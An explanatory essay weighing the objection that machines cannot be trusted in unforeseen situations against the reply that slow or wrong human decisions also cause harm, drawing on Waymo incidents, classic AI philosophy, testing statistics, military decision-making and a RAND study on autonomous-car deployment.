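# Trusting autonomous machines with unexpected situations: the objection, and the cost of slow or wrong human decisions

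## What the objection and the reply claim

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, automatic shutdown systems in nuclear reactors, some air-defence weapons, and software agents that work through a task on their own. A common objection to all of them is that nobody can vouch for the machine in a novel situation, so a person should decide. A situation is novel if the designers did not foresee it, or if it differs in a relevant way from the ones for which they built, trained and tested the system. The usual reply is that the person may decide wrongly or too late, which can do as much harm as a bad decision by the machine. Engineers have compared people and machines in this way since the 1950s. Robotaxis have since made the question a matter of public dispute, and some of the best-documented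 cases involve them.

### A school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, the self-driving unit of Alphabet, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes what happened next. Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car went by. The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi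 drove on past the extended stop arms, with another car behind it. No crash occurred.

Both sides can cite this incident. The software could not decide on its own something every learner driver has to know. But the car had stopped and referred the question to a person, who got it wrong. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

Waymo's software had made the same mistake without human help a few months earlier. In the autumn of 2025 its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the stop arm was still out. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles in mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus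 Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA reopened the matter a year later because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update. NHTSA has not yet established why the violations continued. The January incident shows that at least one of the later violations involved a person's wrong answer.

A car that stands still in front of a stopped school bus endangers hardly anyone, but one that blocks an ambulance could do serious harm. On 1 March 2026, after a shooting outside an Austin bar killed three people, a Waymo car partway through a U-turn blocked an ambulance. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car away, which took a few minutes. In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, the head of the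 local ambulance service said he did not think the delay had affected any patient, because crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds. If only one ambulance had been on its way, those minutes could have mattered a great deal.

### The objection

Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, allows that a robotaxi may be safer than a human driver on an average road in normal conditions, and asks what it will do when things get unruly. Spelled out, the argument behind that question has four steps:

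1. Situations that the designers did not foresee will occur.
2. Machines are unreliable in such situations.
3. People are more reliable in them than machines are.
4. Therefore, when such a situation occurs, a person should decide.

Hardly anyone disputes that unforeseen situations will occur. The claims about reliability are empirical, and the oldest well-known support for them is a list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951, which Inagaki (2003) reproduces in *Adaptive Automation*. According to the list, people are better at improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, while machines are better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks and doing many things at once. The objection relies on the human strengths and the reply on the machine strengths. The list described the machines of its day, and parts of it are out of date. For example, it rates people as better at storing very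 large amounts of information.

The logic also has a gap, because a person's greater reliability is no reason to let them decide unless they are available, paying attention and able to finish deciding before the harm is done. Inagaki makes a version of this point about assigning tasks by comparative skill in general. Operators tire and may struggle under time pressure, so a designer has to settle who does what *and when*.

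Some critics demand more than step 4 does. Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, argues in Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) that a system unable to handle flashing lights and sirens in a crisis is not ready for public roads, and should stay out of service until its maker proves otherwise. Lohr's demand concerns whether to deploy the machine at all. A company could meet the original objection by hiring a remote worker to answer the car's questions, but that would not satisfy Lohr's demand.

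### The reply

The reply can go into the same form:

1. A person's decision takes time, and it can be wrong.
2. Harm may accrue while the decision is pending.
3. Therefore a comparison between person and machine must count the person's errors and delays as well as the machine's errors.

The reply gives a way to compare human and machine decisions but leaves the result open, so someone who accepts all of it may still think that people should decide in most novel situations. Advocates of autonomy often write as if the reply had shown more.

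In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, for example, Waymo's safety chief defends the company's cars by saying that they do better around school buses than human drivers, and mentions more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own total there was about two dozen at the time. These counts can't be converted to rates without knowing how many times each group met a stopped bus. Ordinary motorists are also the right comparison only for deciding whether robotaxis should replace drivers, whereas the objection is about a person who takes over a decision from the machine. The relevant figure would be how often people in that position answer wrongly or late.

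The popular version of the reply is the slogan that a wrong or slow decision can be as harmful as a bad one. The "wrong or slow" decision is the person's, and the "bad" one is the machine's. Without that distinction the slogan means almost nothing, since a wrong decision is a bad decision. The worker in Novi was wrong, and the removal of the car from the ambulance's path was slow. Because of the word "can", the slogan is only a claim that such harm is possible, not that it is common.

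### Degrees of autonomy

"Let a person decide" could describe many different arrangements. The standard way to sort them is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on steering underwater vehicles remotely. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it then reports. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

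The important step for this dispute is from level 5 to level 6. If the person does not answer, the machine does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. A designer who chooses between them is therefore choosing whether a slow person causes inaction or loses the chance to decide.

A machine with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while a machine with a human on the loop acts as a person watches and can intervene. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) consider the first arrangement suitable when decisions are far apart in time, as in planning a trajectory, and the second when people may decide too slowly. They add a third, with the human out of the loop, for machines that cannot communicate regularly with an operator.

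Robotaxis are hard to place at a single level. Waymo rates its system at Level 4 on the car industry's own scale. Inside a defined area the system does all the driving, no driver has to take over, and the system must manage its own failures and come to a safe stop. (On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 4 is a machine that only makes suggestions.) Waymo adds remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice or confirmation when the system requests it. In Austin the car sent a query about whether the bus had active signals, and the software then chose the action. Formally the machine stayed in charge, but in practice the worker's one-word answer led it to drive past the bus. US Senator Edward Markey (2026), who investigated these remote operations, told the regulator that companies' standards and qualifications for the workers vary widely.

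### Time budgets and fallbacks

Whether a person can usefully decide depends first on the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when action can still prevent the harm, and which varies enormously. On 23 January 2026 a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck her, causing minor injuries. At that speed a car covers about 25 feet every second. No remote worker could have helped before the impact. According to the NTSB, the worker became involved afterwards, calling the emergency services and directing the car to the kerb. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Inagaki says pilots have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, which is enough time only for a trained person already at the controls.

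Waiting can do harm even when the budget is long. The wait cost is the expected harm from leaving a decision unmade for a given time. It was close to nothing for the car facing the school bus, and possibly very high for the car facing the ambulance. Part of any delay is taken up by the handover, the passing of a decision or of control from machine to person or back. For the handover outside the Austin bar, an officer had to reach the car, apparently speak to the company through its loudspeaker, get in and drive.

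While the machine waits, it uses a fallback, a default behavior that designers give it for when it cannot continue normally. Typical fallbacks are stopping, slowing down and shutting off non-essential functions. Hobbs and Li describe a related safeguard called run time assurance, in which a simple, fully understood program monitors a complex controller and changes its commands when they would break a safety limit. A fallback has consequences of its own. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, robotaxis stalled at dark traffic lights.

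### Three meanings of "unexpected"

The word "unexpected" covers at least three different things, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another.

Some unexpected situations are rare cases of a known kind. Engineers can rehearse these and estimate how often they will come up. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and carried on at reduced speed. Waymo had plainly anticipated floods, since the car could detect them, but the car responded wrongly. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

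Some unexpected situations are unforeseen combinations of known things, as in the school-bus fault of autumn 2025. Waymo's software had one rule for staying put at a stopped school bus and another for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. Waymo told NHTSA that an update then changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the update, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. The developers were familiar with each part, but combinations are hard to test because there are so many of them. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs, without counting groups of three or more.

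An event *of a new kind* fits none of the categories the designers had. Examples are hard to give, because a designer who can describe such an event in advance has begun to foresee it. None of the Waymo incidents above is an example.

The public argument tends to treat these as the same. In a July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) complained that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The regulator refused to treat such scenes as "edge cases", the engineers' term for inputs at the far end of what a system must handle. If that is right, these failures are ordinary defects, and they are weaker evidence about truly novel situations than critics suppose. They are still some evidence, because a maker whose cars have trouble with foreseeable situations has given little reason to trust them in novel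 ones.

### Where the two sides part

Four questions are left, and most of the disagreement comes down to them.

Whether humans or machines cope better with surprise may depend on which of the three meanings of "surprise" applies. It may also depend on whether the human is a pilot in the cockpit or a remote worker who has just received a query from a car in another state.

The objection is strongest where a machine can stop and wait without doing much harm. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a stopped car may block an ambulance.

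A machine may not detect that a situation is beyond its abilities. Any scheme in which it asks for help relies on novelty detection, which means estimating whether the current input is unlike what its makers prepared it for. The robotaxi on East Oltorf Street did register uncertainty, but the cars that pulled away from school buses the previous autumn did so because their software rated moving off as the correct action, and nothing in that state triggers a request for help.

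A person might err half as often as the machine but take two minutes longer to decide. Waiting for that person is better if the delay is expected to cause less harm than the machine's additional errors would.

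## The case against trusting machines with the unexpected

The objection depends on the claim that machines are unreliable in situations nobody foresaw. The failures in Austin support this claim only weakly, because they were ordinary defects. General arguments, most of them older than any driverless car, support it better. They begin with the observation that no list of instructions covers every case.

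### Rules run out

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and answered nine objections to the idea. One of them, "The Argument from Informality of Behaviour", includes the example of a driver who has a rule to stop at red and go at green, but finds both lights showing together because of a fault. Stopping may seem safest, but it may well cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that it seems impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even just for traffic lights.

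Turing rejected only what his opponents inferred from this. They argued that people would be machines if they had a complete set of rules to live by, that people have no such rules, and that people are therefore not machines. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something could be a machine without having rules of conduct, just as a street can be wet without rain if someone has washed it. Turing suspected that people were confusing rules of conduct with laws of behavior. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can know and act on, such as "stop at red". Laws of behavior are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, for example that a man squeaks if you pinch him. The argument becomes valid if it is about laws of behavior, because anything governed by such laws is some sort of machine, and every machine is governed by such laws. But nobody can establish the premise that there are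 no such laws for people, since nobody can ever say that they have searched enough.

The concession strengthens the objection, because a machine that works from a written list will meet cases the list omits. The rebuttal does not rule out that a machine could cope without a complete list, as people do.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that digital computers could handle unexpected situations. He accepted that physical laws govern the body, but programmers don't simulate a driver's molecules. They need rules about facts and decisions, and physics gives no reason to think that a complete set of those exists. His main argument, taken from Wittgenstein, is a regress. To apply a rule, you have to recognize that the situation calls for it. If that takes a second rule, applying the second takes a third, and so on without end. People escape the regress because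 at some point they simply see what the situation calls for. Dreyfus argued that a computer can stop it only by reacting to fixed features of its input, whatever the context. He thought that skills such as driving show the difference. A learner follows rules slowly and awkwardly, while a practiced driver, in his view, has gained a more flexible ability and is not just following the same rules unconsciously.

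Dreyfus's example of a horse race comes closest to the present dispute. He allows that a computer restricted to the racing form (the horse's age, its jockey, its past results) might do better than an average bettor. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or, in the philosopher Charles Taylor's addition, the jockey's mother may have died yesterday. A bettor who happens to read the obituary sees at once that it matters, even though nobody would normally class it as a fact about horse racing. A program that checks every fact it holds for relevance will never finish, but if it leaves out whole classes of facts, it will sometimes miss the decisive one.

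Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus took his own failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. Papert has turned out to be right about many of the examples. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who claimed that no imaginable program could work out that the "pen" in "The box was in the pen" is a child's playpen. Current language models do this easily. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus expected progress on the hardest tasks to need an entirely different sort of computer, but it came on ordinary digital chips. He still deserves some credit, because the models learned from examples, without anyone writing down the rules for "pen".

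### The oars and the bomb

People trying to build intelligent machines ran into the same difficulty. No one can list every condition an action needs to succeed, which McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, calls the qualification problem. To cross a river by rowboat, for example, the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always add another condition. McCarthy imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to a man who suggests walking to a bridge, because the puzzle doesn't rule one out. Told to use the boat, the man worries that it may leak, and then that a sea monster may swallow it.

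McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal way of jumping to conclusions. Suppose a program's facts say that A, B and C are blocks. Circumscription adds the conjecture that nothing else is a block, and if someone later adds that D is a block, the program drops the conjecture. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from some premises still follows when you add more. In the boat example, the program assumes that the only obstacles are the ones its facts imply. McCarthy says the result is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a novel situation, the missing fact may be the one that matters. He doubted that probabilities would help, because people have to think of a sea monster before they can give it a low probability, and they normally settle on the ordinary reading of a situation without considering such things.

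Having the facts may not be enough either. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but doesn't infer that the bomb will come along, and the bomb explodes.

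The designers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of an action before taking it. R1D1 also thinks of pulling the wagon. It proves that this will not change the color of the walls, and the bomb explodes just as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

Their next model, R2D1, has a method for identifying irrelevant consequences so that it can ignore them. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers yell at it to act, it replies that it is busy finding thousands of irrelevant consequences and adding each one to a list of things to ignore. The bomb explodes again before R2D1 acts.

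This is the frame problem. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) describes it as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magic can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context. More knowledge doesn't solve it. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 perfect probabilities for everything: 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to pick out the probability about the bomb in time.

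R1 fails by acting too soon, and the other two by thinking for too long. In this story the machines cause the delay, whereas defenders of autonomy usually blame people for slowness. Many modern systems avoid the delay because they do not deduce consequences one by one. A typical vision network, for example, does about the same amount of computation for every image. Such a system is more likely to fail as R1 did, quickly and despite already having the relevant information. The school-bus fault of autumn 2025, in which the software applied the wrong one of two rules, was somewhat similar.

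### Learning from examples

Developers who train a system on examples do not have to list every condition in advance. Turing expected machines to learn this way, but he also expected that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine.

The engineer Mary Cummings describes the resulting failures in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). She calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. A vision system can fail when snow covers part of a lane marking or a branch obscures a sign. In one experiment she cites, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the algorithm classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In Las Vegas in 2017, a truck driver backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, expecting it to back up as well. The shuttle could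 not reverse and had no rule for the situation, and the vehicles collided.

Cummings explains these failures by distinguishing bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which fills in gaps from expectation and experience. She ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Staying in a lane involves little, stopping at a stop sign somewhat more, and recognizing a stop sign half covered by leaves more still. The most uncertain task is making sense of several signs that contradict each other, which is much the same problem as Turing's red and green lights. In her view, machine learning did well at the first of these tasks but lacked the top-down reasoning needed for the hardest.

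Some of this is now out of date. Cummings put driverless cars at level 6 on NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness, meaning a prototype had worked in a *relevant* environment but not yet in a *realistic* one (level 7). By late 2025 Waymo had about 3,000 driverless cars. Current AI models can also identify a half-covered sign and discuss what to do about contradictory ones. Her conclusion that AI should not run safety-critical systems without significant human oversight therefore needs an argument other than that machines can't do these things.

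A better argument starts from what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together fairly common. When a system fails in one of them, its developers usually collect more examples and retrain it. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubts that it is practical. Dennett had earlier described this kind of patching as a bet on which patterns will come up in future.

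To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. It will then meet a rare situation about every 10,000 miles. After 10 million miles of testing, the developers will have seen fewer than a tenth of the kinds, and a car will still meet an unseen kind about every 11,000 miles. These gaps matter less if a system that has learned to handle some rare situations can also handle kinds it has never seen. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far such learning carries over.

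### What a clean record proves

Testing can show that a system works without anyone understanding how. But rare failures take a great many tests to rule out. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance:

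(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, if a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and a single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

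The bound also holds only for conditions like the ones sampled, in the same proportions. If one trial in 100,000 involves a rare kind of situation, a million trials will include only about ten of that kind. When all million are clean, the overall bound is three in a million, but the bound for the rare kind is about 26%. If the rare kind never came up, the trials give no bound for it. A company can therefore have an excellent overall safety record while its machine fails in a quarter of the rare situations the objection is about.

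The record also applies only to one version of the system. Strictly, it has to start again after an update unless the developers can show that the update didn't change the relevant behavior, and it was an update that introduced the school-bus fault. New hardware has a similar effect. Cummings notes that when a car gets a new lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser, its developers have to recalibrate and retrain the software that combines the sensor readings.

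A tester may not be able to work out from the cases tried how a system will behave in others. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one, and he defied anyone to predict its answers to untried numbers. His program is an extreme case, because most useful systems treat similar inputs similarly, and testing would be nearly pointless if they didn't. But inputs that look similar to a person may not be similar for the machine, as the stickers on the stop sign show.

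Mathematical checks can find errors that testing misses. In model checking, a program works through every state that a model of the software can reach. Freed and colleagues report in *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, a NASA-led paper from about 2005, that analysis of one control program found five errors in how its simultaneous tasks interacted that extensive testing had missed. But model checking covers only the properties someone has written down, and only in the world as someone has modeled it, so it leaves out things nobody anticipated, such as McCarthy's sea monster.

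### Why NASA's managers declined

Freed and colleagues set out to explain why NASA had long paid for research on intelligent control but had hardly ever flown it. Intelligent control is their term for software that makes decisions too complex for conventional programs. Most mission managers considered it an unacceptable risk. Even the best-known exception, the Remote Agent on the Deep Space One probe, was meant to run the whole mission but had only partial control for two non-critical weeks.

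The managers had good reasons. The software's decisions were hard to understand and inspect, and therefore hard to evaluate. Some of the software came from research projects that aimed to publish something new, and was unlikely to meet flight standards. The rest was custom-built, so the mission would be its first real use. Makers of airliner automation can flight-test it extensively. Any design flaws that remain rarely lead to catastrophe, because safety margins are large, pilots can take over immediately and a flight can be aborted with little loss. Space missions are rarer and leave far less room for error.

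Freed and colleagues think the best single source of trust is probably a long history of use, preferably in varied applications and by many users. They describe a control program called 3T that ran an experimental water-recycling system at NASA's Johnson Space Center, unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours. But managers who fly only proven software don't help new software build such a history. Freed and colleagues suggest giving software authority in small steps, starting with something like the exact timing of commands.

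The managers were cautious and had a lot to lose, so their refusals two decades ago are not evidence that the technology would have failed. But it is still hard to evaluate. Morris, Maddalon and Miner, in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy* (2020), ask how an authority can set objective criteria for certifying a drone when the designer cannot fully explain how it makes decisions.

### Confidently wrong, and wrong together

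A person who doesn't know how to handle a situation will often hesitate, slow down or ask somebody. A machine may show no such sign. A typical image classifier divides a total score of 100% among the categories it has learned. When an image belongs to none of them, the scores still add up to 100%, and one wrong category can score far above the rest. The altered stop sign was classified as a speed limit sign rather than as unknown.

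Copies of the same software also tend to make the same mistake. Take an odd situation that 1% of human drivers would get wrong. If 1,000 drivers meet it independently, about ten will err. Now take 1,000 cars running identical software, and suppose there is a 1% chance that the software gets this situation wrong. The expected number of errors is again ten, but it is made up of a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a thousand. (Real cars would differ a little in position and sensor readings, so the split would be less clean.)

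If each error does separate and equal harm, the two cases are equally bad on average. But the harm often grows faster than the number of errors. Traffic can get around one stalled car, but a blackout like San Francisco's could stall a few hundred at once, which may block the routes that ambulances need.

Shared errors also weaken backups. Two independent checkers that each miss 1% of problems will both miss only one in 10,000. Two copies of the same checker will both miss one in 100, so the second adds nothing. Morris and colleagues list standard safety engineering methods that address this, including dissimilar redundancy (using backups of a different design) and analysis of common causes of failure.

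Identical copies also have an advantage, because one correction can fix the whole fleet, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. But the correction has to work, and Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update meant to prevent it. Human errors are not fully independent either. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus, and some of those drivers may well have been following the car in front.

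### People have no complete rules either

None of this shows that a person would do better. Nobody has given people a complete set of rules either, and McCarthy points out that they also jump to conclusions. Dennett calls the frame problem everyone's problem, and credits AI with discovering it. People can plan how to move a piano, even walk the whole route, and still get stuck on an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suspects that we seldom paint ourselves into corners mainly because we remember stories about people who did and keep checking how things are going.

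Incomplete rules therefore count against machines only if people have something else to rely on when the rules don't cover a situation, and machines lack it. Dreyfus thought this was bodily skill together with having something at stake, as when the bettor notices the obituary because he wants to pick the winner. Dennett described a deeper understanding that people fall back on when their shortcuts fail, and Cummings pointed to top-down reasoning. When they wrote, machines had little or none of this. Today's learned systems clearly have some, and finding out how much they have compared with a person requires measurement rather than argument.

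The point about testing applies to people as well. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, which by the rule of three shows almost nothing about how the learner would handle rare emergencies. It is still reasonable to license drivers, because we have more than a century of experience of other people driving, and people are alike enough for most of it to carry over. This is the long history of use that Freed and colleagues wanted for software. A newly trained system doesn't have one, and it may make mistakes that no sober driver would, such as taking a stop sign with four stickers on it for a speed limit sign.

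I think the most defensible version of the objection is that we know much less about what a machine will do in a novel situation than about what a person will do, even if the machine turns out to handle it better.

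## The case that slow or wrong human decisions cost as much

Uncertainty about what a machine will do is a reason to give the decision to a person only if the person can decide in time and is likely to decide well. Defenders of autonomy doubt that people meet both conditions often enough. They make four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Four claims

Delaying a decision can do serious harm. In May 2015 an Amtrak train from Philadelphia to New York entered a curve at over 100 mph, more than double the speed limit, and derailed, killing eight people. ACM Ubiquity's *Can Robots Be Trusted?*, an essay published the following month, points out that an automatic system for stopping trains in danger covered the whole route except the portion where the train derailed. Industry groups were pressing for a later deadline to install such systems. During the delay, safety on that curve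 depended on the engineer alone. Other delays, like the robotaxi's wait at the school bus, do almost no harm.

Some emergencies also leave less time than any human needs to respond, as in the Santa Monica collision. Some fighter jets now pull up by themselves when they are about to hit the ground. When no person could respond in time, the choice is between a machine that assesses the situation and a fixed rule that someone wrote beforehand, such as braking for anything in the way. A lack of time is therefore a reason to make the action automatic, but not to prefer a sophisticated machine to a simple one.

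People also make mistakes, so the fair test of a machine is whether it decides better than a person would. Advocates often quote an NHTSA figure, repeated in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), that driver-related errors cause more than 90% of car crashes. This shows how much room there is to improve on human drivers, but not how much machines would improve on them, since a self-driving car could prevent crashes caused by drinking or texting and still drive into a flood. Crash statistics also leave out the times when a driver coped with something strange, which are the cases the objection is about.

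Finally, one person who answers questions from many machines becomes a bottleneck. Suppose that questions reach a remote worker at random and take *s* minutes each on average, and that answering them fills a share *ρ* of the worker's time. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the average time from question to answer is

*T* = *s* / (1 − *ρ*)

If one worker needs two minutes to answer a question and 15 questions arrive per hour, the worker is busy half the time and a machine gets its answer after four minutes on average. At 27 questions per hour, the average rises to 20 minutes. At 30 or more, the queue keeps growing. Novel situations can be worse because they may affect many machines at once. If a blackout made 300 cars request help at the same time, ten workers would need an hour to answer them all. A company can hire more workers, so the severity of the bottleneck depends partly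 on how much the company spends.

### Lucy and the conveyor belt

The natural response to two imperfect deciders is to combine them. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that this will fail in a fast war. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, which appeared on 12 September 2024, attacks the Pentagon's view that AI should advise commanders while people keep control of lethal decisions. They reconstruct the reasoning behind that view in four steps:

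1. People have valuable decision-making abilities that machines lack.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that people lack.
3. Together they have more abilities than either has alone.
4. Therefore they will perform better together than either would alone.

Hill and Gerras doubt that people make better decisions than machines. But they mainly argue that even if people do, it doesn't necessarily follow that people should decide, because a person adds abilities to a fast system but also slows it down.

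They predict that such a system will get worse in stages. Demand for decisions rises because armies are adding sensors, deploying autonomous systems in large numbers and linking everything in complicated networks. The officers can't slow the flow of events, so a bottleneck forms. They tire, and decide badly, late or not at all. Each late decision makes the ones after it more out of date, so the delays compound. The officers could ask for help, but everyone else needs it too, and giving up goes against military culture, so they improvise.

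The title comes from an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. They can't keep up and start hiding chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates got through and orders the belt sped up. Officers who improvise could hide their overload from their superiors in the same way.

Hill and Gerras describe three ways officers may improvise. They may bundle decisions, approving a package of machine recommendations without knowing what each one involves. The human is then on the loop, even if the army still describes the arrangement as "in the loop". They may also defer to the machine and skip the checks that procedure requires. One user of Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and adding nothing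 except "a stamp of approval". Or they may change the machine's settings without permission, for example by lowering the priority of some decisions, allowing themselves longer to respond, displaying less information or letting the machine handle more cases alone. These changes help the officer but can disrupt other parts of the system that depend on the old settings.

The prediction about deference has experimental support. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe a 1999 flight-simulator study in which some participants had an automated aid that warned them of problems. When the aid gave no warning, they noticed only 59% of the problems, while participants without the aid noticed 97% of the same problems. This happened outside combat, so deference evidently doesn't require the pressure of battle.

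French and Lindsay also blame deference for the worst case they discuss. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after the ship's radar system, by their account, had identified it as a fighter. But the US Navy's inquiry found that the system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. If so, much of the fault lay with people who misread correct data in a hurry, and the case supports the reply more than it supports the reply's critics.

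Lavender is weaker evidence for Hill and Gerras's argument than it first seems. Another user complained that "the targets never end", with 36,000 more waiting, but the software had produced that queue. Nothing in the accounts Hill and Gerras quote suggests that a target would have been lost if the reviewer had taken ten minutes, and commanders could have asked for a shorter list. Letting the machine decide alone would have removed the 20-second check without making the list more accurate.

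The general argument has a similar gap. Hill and Gerras object to deference because the machine ends up making decisions that its designers meant it only to inform. That is dangerous only if the machine isn't good enough to make them. They give good reasons to think that human control can become nominal, but someone who accepts those reasons could respond by slowing the flow of decisions until people can judge them properly. To rule that out, they must also assume that an enemy sets the pace.

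### Waiting for better cars

The argument about delay also applies to deciding whether to allow a machine at all. A regulator who keeps driverless cars off the road until they are nearly perfect leaves people driving in the meantime, and more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, estimated how that wait would affect road deaths. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

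Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, and in the long term waiting never saved lives. At best the death tolls were similar, and at worst waiting cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, against the average driver | 10% better | about 90% better |
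| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The initial 10% advantage contributes little to the difference. In the early scenario, the cars are about 90% safer by 2035, five years before the strict policy lets anyone buy one, and by 2040 they have been replacing human drivers for two decades. They improve sooner because they learn from driving, and wide use gives them more driving to learn from. The size of the estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If small fleets could improve just as quickly, waiting might cause few or no additional deaths, but Kalra and Groves thought this implausible. Their model can't determine whether they are right because, as RAND explains, it only calculates the results of whatever its user assumes about how fast the cars improve and spread.

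Kalra thought the right threshold for selling autonomous cars was probably somewhere between beating the average driver and near perfection. She did not set it at the lower end because a single crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. RAND disclosed that her spouse co-founded Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the report.

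The study is now partly out of date. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, although Waymo began offering driverless rides in Phoenix that year. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an institute that US insurers fund, covers 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Their crash rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver, while people drove more than 4,000 times as far. A small fleet thus came fairly close to the 75% threshold, at least for crashes in general and in a few cities. That makes waiting for the threshold look less harmful than Kalra and Groves expected. It also means that regulators who keep such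 cars out today are rejecting a much larger improvement than the 10% in the study.

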